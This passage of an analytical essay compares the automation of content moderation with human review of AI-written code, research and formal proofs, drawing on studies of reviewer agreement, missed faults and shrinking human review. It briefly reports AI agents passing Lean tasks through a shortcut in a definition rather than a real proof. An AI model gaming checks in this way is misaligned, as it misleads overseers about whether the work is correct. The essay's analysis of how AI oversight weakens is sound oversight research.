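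More than 750 members of the public sent the Board comments that met its terms. Many had lost their own accounts and believed that software had made the decision without human oversight, even on appeal. These commenters are not a representative sample, and a user usually cannot tell who or what rejected an appeal. The Board could not take up their cases because it has no authority to hear users' appeals about lost accounts. It considered this ban only because Meta referred it. The Board asked for appeals that let users explain themselves in writing and have people review borderline cases first. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, the Board also wants Meta to tell users when it has used AI to penalise them.

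The Board does not oppose moderation by language models. Its co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, thought such models might mistakenly remove legitimate speech less often, explain decisions better and improve moderation in less common languages. But they also worried that the models would in effect determine what people may say, without human rights at the centre of those decisions. They called for independent oversight of human moderation too, so their call would still apply if the models became more accurate than people.

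In October 2026 the Oversight Board announced research to develop guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes "early, confidential access" to Meta's deployment of its new system. This access could let the Board study how the system treats many kinds of post, including those nobody appeals about. But because the access is confidential, other researchers cannot check the Board's conclusions against the same evidence, and the public will have to rely on what the Board can publish.

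The Board also asked the public how companies should test and audit such systems, design appeals, and decide which posts to send to people. By then Meta had reportedly handed about half of its human review requests to language models. Meta had its own tests, but its outside reviewers were still working out how to check the system months after it began making decisions on a large scale.

### Who would appeal against faulty code?

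When a platform removes a post, the user knows what has happened and has a reason to object. AI-written code rarely has such an obvious complainant. In the earlier example, an AI agent made password-reset emails arrive faster but deleted the line that made old links expire. The developer who asked for the change got faster emails and had no reason to complain. Customers could not see the deleted line, and nobody told them about it. If a thief later used an old link, the victim might assume that somebody had guessed the password.

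The faulty change is therefore more like a dangerous post that nobody has reported than a harmless post that a platform has removed. Customers who report faults, security researchers and engineers who investigate failures could all act as appellants. A single good report could help more people than a successful appeal against a removed post, because restoring the deleted line would protect every customer. But such a report usually comes after the change has taken effect, and outsiders can rarely read a commercial product's code.

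Developers would complain about an AI code reviewer that blocked their good changes, because they would know about each refusal and want their work merged. A company that judged the reviewer by the number of complaints could reduce that number by making the reviewer more permissive. More faulty changes would then get through, and the people those changes put at risk would not know there was anything to appeal.

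## The objection that posts are easier to judge than code or research

Customers whom a faulty code change puts at risk do not complain, because they cannot see the fault, and an engineer who reads the change may not see it either. This suggests an objection to the whole comparison with moderation:

1. A post is short, and a person can judge it in moments.
2. The moderator needs no later evidence, because everything that matters is on the screen.
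3. Code and research are long, take expertise to check, and may fail months after somebody approves them.
4. Software could take over moderation because the judgements were quick and simple, so its success there tells us little about harder work.

If these premises are true, the review of posts and the review of code or research could turn out differently, but the premises don't establish which will fare better.

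### Why the same difference supports opposite conclusions

The difficulty of judging code and research may be reassuring, if companies keep people on that work because mistakes there do more damage. But it could also put oversight in greater danger, which is alarming, since a reviewer who seldom finds the faults adds little protection, and nobody may notice when that reviewer stops looking properly.

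A simple calculation shows how both can follow. Let p be the probability that a change still contains a serious fault after tests and AI reviewers have examined it, d the chance that a human reviewer finds the fault, L what the fault would cost the company, and c what the review costs. Human review saves the company money when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose 2 percent of changes reach the reviewer with a fault that would cost $50,000, and the reviewer finds half of these faults. Each review then saves $500 on average, which justifies spending $200 on two hours of an engineer's time. If an AI reviewer first catches four-fifths of the faults, the human review saves only $100, which is less than it costs.

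Harder work tends to have a higher L, which favours keeping human reviewers, but also a lower d and a higher c, which favour dropping them. L includes only the company's own losses, so the company has little reason to pay a reviewer to catch faults when customers bear the loss.

### How often moderators disagree

Some posts take far longer than a moment to judge. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) covers one, a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament that a small news outlet posted on Facebook in May 2023 and that Meta's systems flagged 45 times. The speaker described ancient Egyptians sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile, and recalled having said that Pakistan would not heal until officials, including the military, were "hanged". He counted himself among those who should be sacrificed.

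Two reviewers reached opposite verdicts on the post. One thought it broke the rule against inciting violence, and it stayed up only because the outlet's account was in a programme that gives some posts an extra check. In April 2024, almost a year after the outlet posted it, the Board agreed with Meta's experts that it broke no rule.

Much of the information that decided the case came from outside the post. The Board consulted experts on Pakistani language and politics, who explained that politicians there often use such violent imagery. It also considered the approaching election and the speaker's reputation as a moderate. Part of the rule itself was not public. At the time, the exception for posts that raise awareness appeared only in Meta's internal guidance.

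Meta sent the Board this case because it was difficult, so the case cannot show how common such disagreement is. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit forums over five years. About one action in seven was part of a dispute, in which at least two moderators took opposing actions on the same item. Many of these disputes were between a person and a bot, typically with the bot removing a comment and the person restoring it.

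It is less clear how often people disagreed with each other. Alipour and colleagues report that 54 percent of disputed actions were in cases that involved only people, but that only 8 percent of disputed sequences began and ended with a person. These figures are hard to reconcile. The moderators were also volunteers, mostly on political forums, and the logs stop in November 2022. A dispute appears in the logs only if a second moderator acted on the item, so the logs omit decisions that a colleague would have opposed but never saw.

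Studies in which several people judge the same posts avoid that last problem. They usually report kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two moderators each remove 10 percent of posts. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of posts, mostly by leaving them up. If they agree on 91 percent, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, and of every 100 posts that one of them removes, the other would remove only 55.

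Published values are often around this level. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 among annotators who sorted tweets into three categories. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), people judging Arabic posts reached 0.522 when they applied Facebook's written rules and 0.366 when they gave their personal opinion. The rules evidently helped, but they did not eliminate disagreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports only 0.27 between two researchers, though they assessed posts on which AI models had disagreed, which are harder than average. Professional moderators who train together might agree more often.

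Most posts are harmless and easy to approve. But careful people would disagree about a large minority of the posts that somebody might remove. Platforms automated moderation anyway, so the need for difficult judgement is not enough to keep people in a job.

### Disputed values and hidden faults

Moderators who disagree about a post have usually seen all of it. The two reviewers of the parliament speech could watch the same video and still differ about whether the rule should cover it. Code reviewers often fail instead by missing a fault. An engineer might approve the faster password-reset emails without noticing the deleted line. If a colleague later pointed it out, they would be unlikely to argue about whether old links should work for ever.

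These failures need different remedies. A platform can settle a dispute over values by rewriting the rule or by giving somebody the authority to decide. Neither remedy reveals a fault that every reviewer has missed, and nor does a vote among those reviewers. To find it, the software company needs more time for each review, better tests, or a reviewer who looks in different places. Once someone has found the fault, though, the company can usually confirm it beyond argument, which a platform often cannot do with a disputed post.

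The division between posts and code is not perfect. An advert from a fraudulent shop can look the same as one from an honest shop, so a moderator cannot tell from it whether the goods will arrive. Engineers disagree about how much a fault matters. When two developers rated the severity of faults for *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), their agreement, measured by a kappa weighted for the size of each disagreement, was 0.315.

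A reviewer can also read every line of a program and still not know the fact that makes it wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that included an insurance function that always divided the premium by 365 days, although the industry convention was to use the actual number of days. That convention appeared nowhere in the code. The AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the faults of this kind, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The experiments did not test people, but an engineer who had never worked in insurance would have the same difficulty as a moderator who knew nothing about Pakistani politics.

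### The cost of checking code

The audit of 1,825 posts described earlier, which measures an error rate to within one percentage point, would take about 30 hours at one minute per post. An audit of 1,825 code changes would take 3,650 hours at two hours per change, or roughly two years of one person's work. Both review times are assumptions, and actual times vary enormously.

Two hours may be too long for small changes. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), software practitioners had up to ten minutes to review each file of about 77 lines. At that pace the audit would take about 300 hours. But the study did not measure how many faults the participants found, so it does not show that ten minutes is enough.

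Sampling also saves a software company less work than it saves a platform. A platform can check 1,825 decisions out of a billion. A company that merges 2,000 changes a year would have to check about 950 of them, nearly half, for the same precision.

### How many faults reviewers find

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting faults in code and counting how many of the faults people find. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one small piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chatbot. They then planted faults in both, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked each person to find them. Participants also searched for faults in a third piece of code they had never seen, which was the task closest to a reviewer's.

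In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 developers reviewed short programs, either unaided or starting from a review by ChatGPT. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), participants wrote tests for a system with 38 known defects, some by hand and some with AI help.

| Experiment | Task | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Search code they wrote by hand | 88.5% on average |
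| Oertel and colleagues | Search code they wrote with AI help | 80% on average |
| Oertel and colleagues | Search unfamiliar code | 66.9% on average |
| *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* | Review a short program, with or without a ChatGPT review | Median of 50% |
| *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* | Write tests by hand | 3.7 of 38 on average |
| *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* | Write tests with AI help | 6.5 of 38 on average |

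These percentages come from different tasks and should not be averaged. The highest come from the tasks least like ordinary work. The Java exercises were tiny, and participants knew that the code contained faults. They still missed a third of the faults in unfamiliar code, and about 13 percent of the places they marked in it were not faults. A reviewer of a real change has much more to read and does not know whether it contains any faults.

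The ChatGPT reviews from 2024 already listed 42 percent of the planted faults on average, yet developers who started from these reviews did no better than those who worked alone. The developers with ChatGPT reviews concentrated on the lines it had commented on and found few other faults. When the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted fault, developers usually kept the whole list. They recognised faults they were shown much more reliably than they found faults themselves.

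Missed faults also make an audit understate the fault rate. If 5 percent of changes contain a serious fault and auditors find two-thirds of those faults, they will report a rate of about 3.3 percent. The company would have to plant known faults to learn how many its auditors miss.

AI reviewers now find many of the faults that people overlook. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs from real projects and separated those that people found before merging a change from those that got past the project's checks and were found only afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6 percent of the first group and 64.2 percent of the second within its top five comments. The benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody has found, and the AI reviewers did worse on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the program. Even so, the result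 weakens the idea that people will keep doing the hard checking because only they can do it.

Something similar may be true of research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One noted that an AI reviewer had found an apparent error in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened. If real, the error would invalidate the paper's core data. Another admitted not reading all the code needed to confirm what the AI had found. An AI reviewer can therefore find a hidden fault and still leave the scientist unsure whether it is real.

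### Whether reviewers take more care over harder work

The reassuring conclusion requires people to slow down when a change is difficult or risky, and in surveys they say they do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. About 61 percent said they demand more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If doubts remained, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, and 19 percent a human-written one. Respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were reluctant to accept high-risk changes without further explanation, even after the automatic tests had passed, whether a person or an AI had written the change.

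Reviewers' behaviour is less encouraging. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision to some code. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI had written the revision had no detectable effect. In the study by Khojah and colleagues, an AI label led practitioners to look at code for longer, but their eye movements did not show a more thorough inspection.

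Practice may also make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The changes had not become smaller, and reviewers in the same projects were approving fewer human-written changes.

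The agents might have written better code as the months passed, which would have made approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality and could not rule this out. They thought declining scrutiny was the better explanation because the reviewers who became most lenient also tended to cut their comments most. That is suggestive, but reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved.

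The surveys and the experiments are compatible, because reviewers can intend to be stricter with difficult changes and still overlook more in them. In that case, a company that asked its staff how carefully they review would get a reassuring answer while its oversight got worse.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some of the hardest work to produce is easy to check. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians write a proof as code, and a computer checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The computer may quickly check a proof that took years to find, and people can rely on the result without following the argument.

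In September 2026 OpenAI proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had found the proof and that checking it with the proof checker Lean gave mathematicians confidence in it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, an AI model took another 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean and verify it. Because OpenAI published the Lean code, anyone can repeat the check.

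People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. The problem's official wording gives several alternative statements, and OpenAI's result settles the ones labelled C and D. Lean can establish that a formal version follows from its assumptions, but it cannot check that version against the official wording. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a definition may differ from the intended one, or that the conditions may be impossible to meet. For example, the sentence "every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes above 2.

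Mistakes of this kind happen. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a group of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, not a real proof. In January 2026, months before OpenAI's result, a user on the discussion forum Lean Zulip (2026) examined an earlier formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem and thought it was wrong. The user remembered that statement as mostly AI-generated.

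Comparing a formal statement with its informal version is much less work than checking a proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. But this task is starting to be automated too. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026. Palomar uses an AI to judge whether each formal statement is a fair version of the informal one, and warns in its policy that this is not expert review.

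The Lean check also does not certify the proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the arguments sometimes differ. The paper's bound on one quantity needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's intermediate results must still check those results themselves.

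How well people can oversee a piece of work therefore depends less on its length or difficulty than on whether someone can state in advance, briefly and exactly, what would make it correct. Mathematicians can often do this. A software team could do it for parts of a program, for instance by requiring that every reset link stop working after an hour. A computer would then catch the deleted line immediately, however long the rest of the change was. But a person would first have to think of the requirement, and much research has no equivalent, because no formal statement can guarantee that a sample was representative or an instrument worked.

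### Meta's product risk reviews

In 2025, Meta began handing its risk reviews of new features to AI, although the work is complex. Staff had to judge whether a feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. This takes expertise, and a mistake may show only after millions of people have used the feature. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) describes internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews, almost all of which people had done until shortly before. If complexity kept people doing a task, these reviews should have been among the last tasks Meta automated.

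Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met those requirements. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. This policy puts the reassuring conclusion into practice, and it may be sound, since many product updates are small and a careful person would approve them quickly. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Some decisions in those areas are surely routine,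 but a mistake could be serious.

The policy depends on somebody recognising which projects are complex. According to the documents, people would review some projects that involved new risks or on which the team wanted more feedback, but the product teams would decide which ones. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta assesses product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

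Hidden faults make this sorting unreliable even if everyone is honest. The team that sped up the password-reset emails would have described a minor improvement, because it did not know about the deleted line. Suppose a company sends the 100 projects that look complex to people and the 900 that look routine to software. If 10 percent of the complex-looking projects and 2 percent of the routine-looking ones contain a serious risk, people will examine 10 dangerous projects and software will handle 18.

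Regulation may have done more to protect human review than the difficulty of the work did. Meta said in an internal announcement that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union, and NPR noted that the EU has stricter rules for platforms. Elsewhere, much depends on Meta's audits of the automated decisions. Auditors can catch a misclassified project only if they examine apparently routine launches closely enough to find risks that the product team never mentioned.

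## Whether human review of AI-written code is shrinking in the same way

Code offers the most direct test of the prediction from moderation, because software teams record who proposed each change and who commented on it. If code review were changing as moderation did, people would be checking a falling share of changes, and companies would be reassigning or dismissing their reviewers. The share has fallen in some places. But the best evidence from companies suggests that human reviewing increased up to early 2026, and the number of changes has grown enormously since then.

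### How much code AI agents write

*Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on activity on its site, found that AI agents wrote the first draft of 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September, according to EconoTimes' summary, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The September total was 110 million, roughly six times the number in March. The figure doesn't show who finished, checked or merged these pull requests, so Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, is right to describe agents as starting them.

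The same numbers imply that people were drafting more changes too. If 17 percent of March's pull requests came to about 18 million, the total was about 108 million, including 90 million drafted by people. If the agents' share in September was between 40 and 45 percent, people drafted between 134 and 165 million that month. Some of those surely contained AI-written code, since programmers can accept an AI's suggestions and then open the pull request themselves. Whoever wrote the code, reviewers had far more to read in September than in March.

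Google measures something different, the share of its new code that AI generates. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that this share reached 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers had to approve the code. This increase is consistent with two possibilities. If Google's engineers wrote as much by hand as before, the total amount of new code must have doubled, and they had twice as much to approve. If the total stayed the same, they wrote half as much by hand and had more time for reviewing.

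Other estimates are weaker. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a small tracker, found marks left by agents on 32.5 percent of a sample of public pull requests in late September. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests naming an agent as co-author in a million open-source projects rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026. Both methods miss agents that leave no mark. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked 1,149 technology professionals how much of their code AI had generated or significantly assisted in 2025. The average of their guesses was 42 percent, according to EconoTimes. All of these sources indicate that AI-written code is now common, but none of them measures how people review it.

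### Fewer changes merged without human review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple decline in human review. It uses the full history of pull requests from a set of public projects in which agents were active. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the proportion had fallen to about 14 percent, close to the steady rate for changes written by people. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this to mean that projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, but later came to treat it much like anyone else's.

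Another possible explanation is that many early users of agents worked alone and never had a reviewer. If larger teams with strict rules began using agents later, the overall rate of unreviewed code would fall even if no team changed its habits.

The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who asked an agent for a change was the only person to review it in 40.1 percent of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Suppose that of 100 merged changes, nobody reviews 14, only the developer who gave the instructions reviews 40, and a colleague reviews 46. Human review coverage is 86 percent if the developer counts as an independent reviewer and 46 percent if the developer counts as the author. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's work under the first definition and less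 often under the second.

Both definitions are reasonable. The developer didn't write the code, so they may see problems its author would miss. But if the request was mistaken, the developer would have trouble noticing. For example, someone who asked only for faster password-reset emails would check that the emails arrived faster.

A rise in coverage is also compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that people approved more agent-written changes, and commented less, as they gained experience reviewing them. More changes may get a human reviewer while each reviewer takes less care. One study measured the number of changes reviewed and the other measured the behaviour of individual reviewers, though Agarwal and colleagues treat the two as opposed on whether oversight is growing stronger or weaker.

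To look for causes, Agarwal and colleagues then analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They concluded that AI does not by itself make review better or worse, and that the outcome depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. They based this theory on what practitioners write, including early enthusiasts and companies selling tools. It would explain why studies of different projects reach opposite results, but nobody has yet tested it.

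### More review, with fewer people in it

The evidence for a decline is clearest in the mix of reviewers. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests from 2025, to see who commented on changes in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They examined agent-written changes in all these projects, then compared agent-written and human-written changes in the projects that had both.

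| | Agent-written, all popular projects | Agent-written, projects with both kinds | Human-written, the same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes examined | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Changes with any recorded review | 39% | 71% | 65% |
| Of those reviewed: AI reviewers only | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| Of those reviewed: people only | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Of those reviewed: both | 31% | 34% | 22% |
| Of all changes: some human participation | 16% | 30% | 31% |

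The middle column shows that 71 percent of the agent-written changes in these projects were reviewed, but in most of those cases only AI tools had commented. Agents alone reviewed about 41 percent of all the changes, people took part in reviewing 30 percent, and 29 percent had no recorded review. People are most likely to quote the 71 percent figure because it sounds like thorough review.

People took part in reviewing almost the same fraction of human-written changes as of AI-written ones, and AI tools were the only reviewers of more than half of the human-written changes that got any review. AI had therefore become a common reviewer of both kinds of code in these projects. Its review of human-written code closely resembles content moderation, where software also judges what people have made.

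Authorship made more difference to what people wrote in their comments. On human-written changes, 94 percent of human comments were classed as ordinary review, a broad category that included short remarks such as "thanks". On agent-written changes the figure was 66 percent, and another 26 percent were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. Such an instruction can be real oversight, when a person has noticed a problem and is having it corrected, but it can also mean only that an automatic test failed and somebody passed the message on.

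A team's review coverage can rise while the human share of review falls. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in one quarter and people review 400 of them. A year later, it merges 3,000 in a quarter. AI tools review 2,400 of these and people review 900, including 600 that the AI tools also review.

| | First quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Changes with any review | 400 (40%) | 2,700 (90%) |
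| Changes with human review | 400 (40%) | 900 (30%) |
| Human share of all reviews | 100% | 27% |

The team could truthfully announce that review coverage had more than doubled, even though people now do only about a quarter of the reviewing. The third row, the chance that a person looks at any given change, is the most informative for oversight. That chance has fallen from 40 to 30 percent, which is a real loss but a much smaller fall than the one in the human share of reviewing.

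### Reviewers as the bottleneck

Inside companies, AI agents have so far made more work for human reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of coding, tasks and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all, assuming the two groups would otherwise have developed similarly. Agents increased lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The number of tasks that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

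Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica article about the study, reports that the time between opening a pull request and merging it rose by 49 percent, the share of pull requests where reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35 percent. It also reports that the share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14 percent. By March 2026, 80 percent of the firms used some AI review, but AI wrote only 23.3 percent of the review comments.

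The last figure allows a rough estimate of how many more comments people wrote. Pull requests rose by 23 percent and comments on each by 35 percent, so total comments rose by about 66 percent. If AI wrote 23.3 percent of that larger total, and hardly any comments before, people wrote about 27 percent more comments than before, even though their share fell from nearly all to 77 percent. But they wrote only about 4 percent more per pull request, so AI may account for most of the increase in comments on each one. The estimate is rough because it combines a March 2026 figure for all the firms with the average effect of adopting agents.

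The near doubling in requests for changes is better evidence of useful review than the longer wait, since a pull request may spend most of that wait in a queue. Either agents were submitting worse code and reviewers noticed, or reviewers were holding agents' code to a higher standard. Similarly, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers had 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion about AI-generated code than about human-written code.

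Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even larger gap between code and finished software. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. By the third generation, commits (saved changes to code) had risen by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to "human bottlenecks in the production chain". Review is an obvious candidate, but so are deciding what to build, testing it with customers and preparing a release.

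They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one can stand in for the other, and a value well below 1 means that extra AI effort does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. In the formula that economists commonly use for this, with equal weights assumed here for simplicity, output Y depends on AI effort A and human effort H as follows:

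Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the elasticity σ is 0.25 (so ρ is −3) and human effort stays the same, a 180 percent rise in AI effort raises output by about 24 percent. Unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 percent. On these assumptions, a company that already has capable agents gains almost nothing from more of them until it adds human effort or needs less of it.

A shortage of reviewers gives companies a reason to hire more of them and also a reason to do without them. Content moderation had the same shortage. Meta first hired many more moderators, then handed much of their work to software. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study had responded mainly by having more of their staff review code. The bottleneck in review shows that people still controlled what these firms released, but not that the firms will want to keep it that way.

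Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on one of the company's models, states that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents at Google work alone, but weaker evidence about review, because the figure mostly describes how people and AI share the work of producing code. A person can steer a change with two sentences of instructions and never read the result, and an engineer may still have to approve the other 12 percent before they take effect.

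Some open-source projects have made human involvement a rule. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those 118, 74 percent, or about 87 projects, required human involvement. The rest of the 1,000 may expect a person to be involved without saying so, but if a project has no written rule, its human review can stop without anyone deciding to end it.

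### What merge rates say about AI reviewers

If AI reviewers did the job as well as people, a fall in the human share would matter less. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared the outcomes of pull requests by type of reviewer. Projects merged 45 percent of those that only AI tools had reviewed (127 of 281) and 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed (804 of 1,176). Part of the gap comes from pull requests that were still open. Excluding those, the rates were 56 and 76 percent.

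Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI cannot effectively replace human reviewers, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because nobody assigned the reviewers at random. Maintainers have little time and tend to spend it on changes they may want. Suppose the reviewer makes no difference to the outcome, and a project merges 80 percent of 400 promising changes and 30 percent of 400 unpromising ones. If people choose to review 300 of the promising changes and 100 of the unpromising ones, and AI reviews the rest, the project merges 270 of the 400 changes that people reviewed (67.5 percent) and 170 of the 400 that AI reviewed (42.5 percent). This gap is slightly larger than the one in the study, and it comes entirely from which changes people chose to review.

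A merge rate doesn't measure quality either, because a good reviewer should lower it if agents submit a lot of bad code. To compare reviewers fairly, a project would have to assign changes to them randomly and count the faults found after merging.

The study also examined the comments on the 98 closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed. In 60 percent of them, at most about three in ten comments raised an important problem, judging by keywords such as those for crashes or security flaws. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the remaining comments were noise that contributed substantially to the failures. But they did not do the same count for merged pull requests, which may have attracted just as much noise.

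In their data, the AI tools only commented on changes, and never formally approved one or demanded a revision when they were the sole reviewer. The classifier that removed the Brazilian breast cancer post made the decision and carried it out, whereas an AI tool that comments on a pull request leaves the decision to whoever merges it. That may well be a person who has read the comments, or one who has read nothing. Agent-only review therefore gives up less human control than automated removal does, at least in data from 2025.

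Companies that sell AI reviewers give a more favorable account. In a 2025 report cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, one such company, Qodo, said that 81 percent of developers who used AI review saw better quality, and that 80 percent of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was switched on. The first figure is customers' opinion of a product, reported by its seller. The second may be accurate, but it doesn't show that those pull requests went unread, because someone may have read them and had no comments.

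### When AI checks the work of AI

An AI reviewer can be very good at finding faults in general but poor at finding those an AI author makes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes that agents write contain a serious fault, and that in tests an AI reviewer finds 80 percent of faults. If it is equally likely to find any fault, it will miss 20. A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the first's would leave four undetected.

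Now suppose that 40 of the 100 faults come from a misunderstanding that the author and both reviewers share, such as a wrong belief about how a software library behaves. The reviewers accept all 40 because the code looks right to them. The first reviewer finds 80 percent of the other 60, leaving 12, and the second leaves two or three. About 42 faults reach customers instead of four. If the team doesn't know about the shared misunderstanding, it has good reason to feel safe, because the author and both reviewers agree.

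An AI author and an AI reviewer could plausibly make the same mistakes, because models learn from much of the same public code and the two may even be the same model. Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI reviewers often check code from their own provider's agents, which raises concerns about a closed loop, but they did not measure its effect. The insurance example in *The Specification as Quality Gate* shows how a shared mistake could happen. An AI author without information about the industry's convention for counting days would make an error, and a reviewer with the same gap would pass it.

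How often an AI reviewer misses the faults that AI agents make will vary with the models and the work, but a team can test for it. The test should use real faults from the team's own agents, because a reviewer may easily find faults that researchers have planted, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and still miss the ones that agents make. If the reviewer does much worse on the real faults than on the planted ones, it shares a weakness with the agents.

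An AI reviewer might also favour code that resembles what it would have written. To test this, the team would have to remove any sign of who wrote each change and compare approval rates for faulty changes only, because a higher approval rate across all changes might mean that its own provider's code is better. If the reviewer approved 30 percent of the faulty changes from its own provider and 15 percent of equally serious ones from another, it would be more lenient towards its own provider's code.

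People share blind spots too. Colleagues learn from each other, follow the same habits and often misunderstand a customer in the same way. The experiments on finding faults also show that a single human reviewer misses many of them. But a person can be worth keeping in the process without being better than the AI. Someone who finds only half of the faults, whether or not the AI would find them, would catch about 21 of the 42 in the example, while a second AI reviewer removed only about ten. A model from another provider might also catch some of these faults, to the extent that its mistakes differ, and so might a test that someone writes from the customer's requirements before the agent begins.

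Moderation has less of this problem, because the software mostly judges what people have posted. The Brazilian user who made the breast cancer post and the classifier that removed it had no shared training that could lead both to make the same error. Spammers do learn which posts get past the software and write more like them, and AI now writes some posts. But a spammer has to find the software's weaknesses by trial and error, while an AI author may share a weakness with its reviewer from the start, without anyone intending it.

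This difference makes the history of moderation too reassuring a guide in one respect. A platform could replace moderators with similarly accurate software and expect roughly the same quality. But if a software company replaces its human reviewers with an AI that, in tests, finds just as many faults, the quality of its code may still fall, because the human reviewers made different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code.

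### What public records leave out

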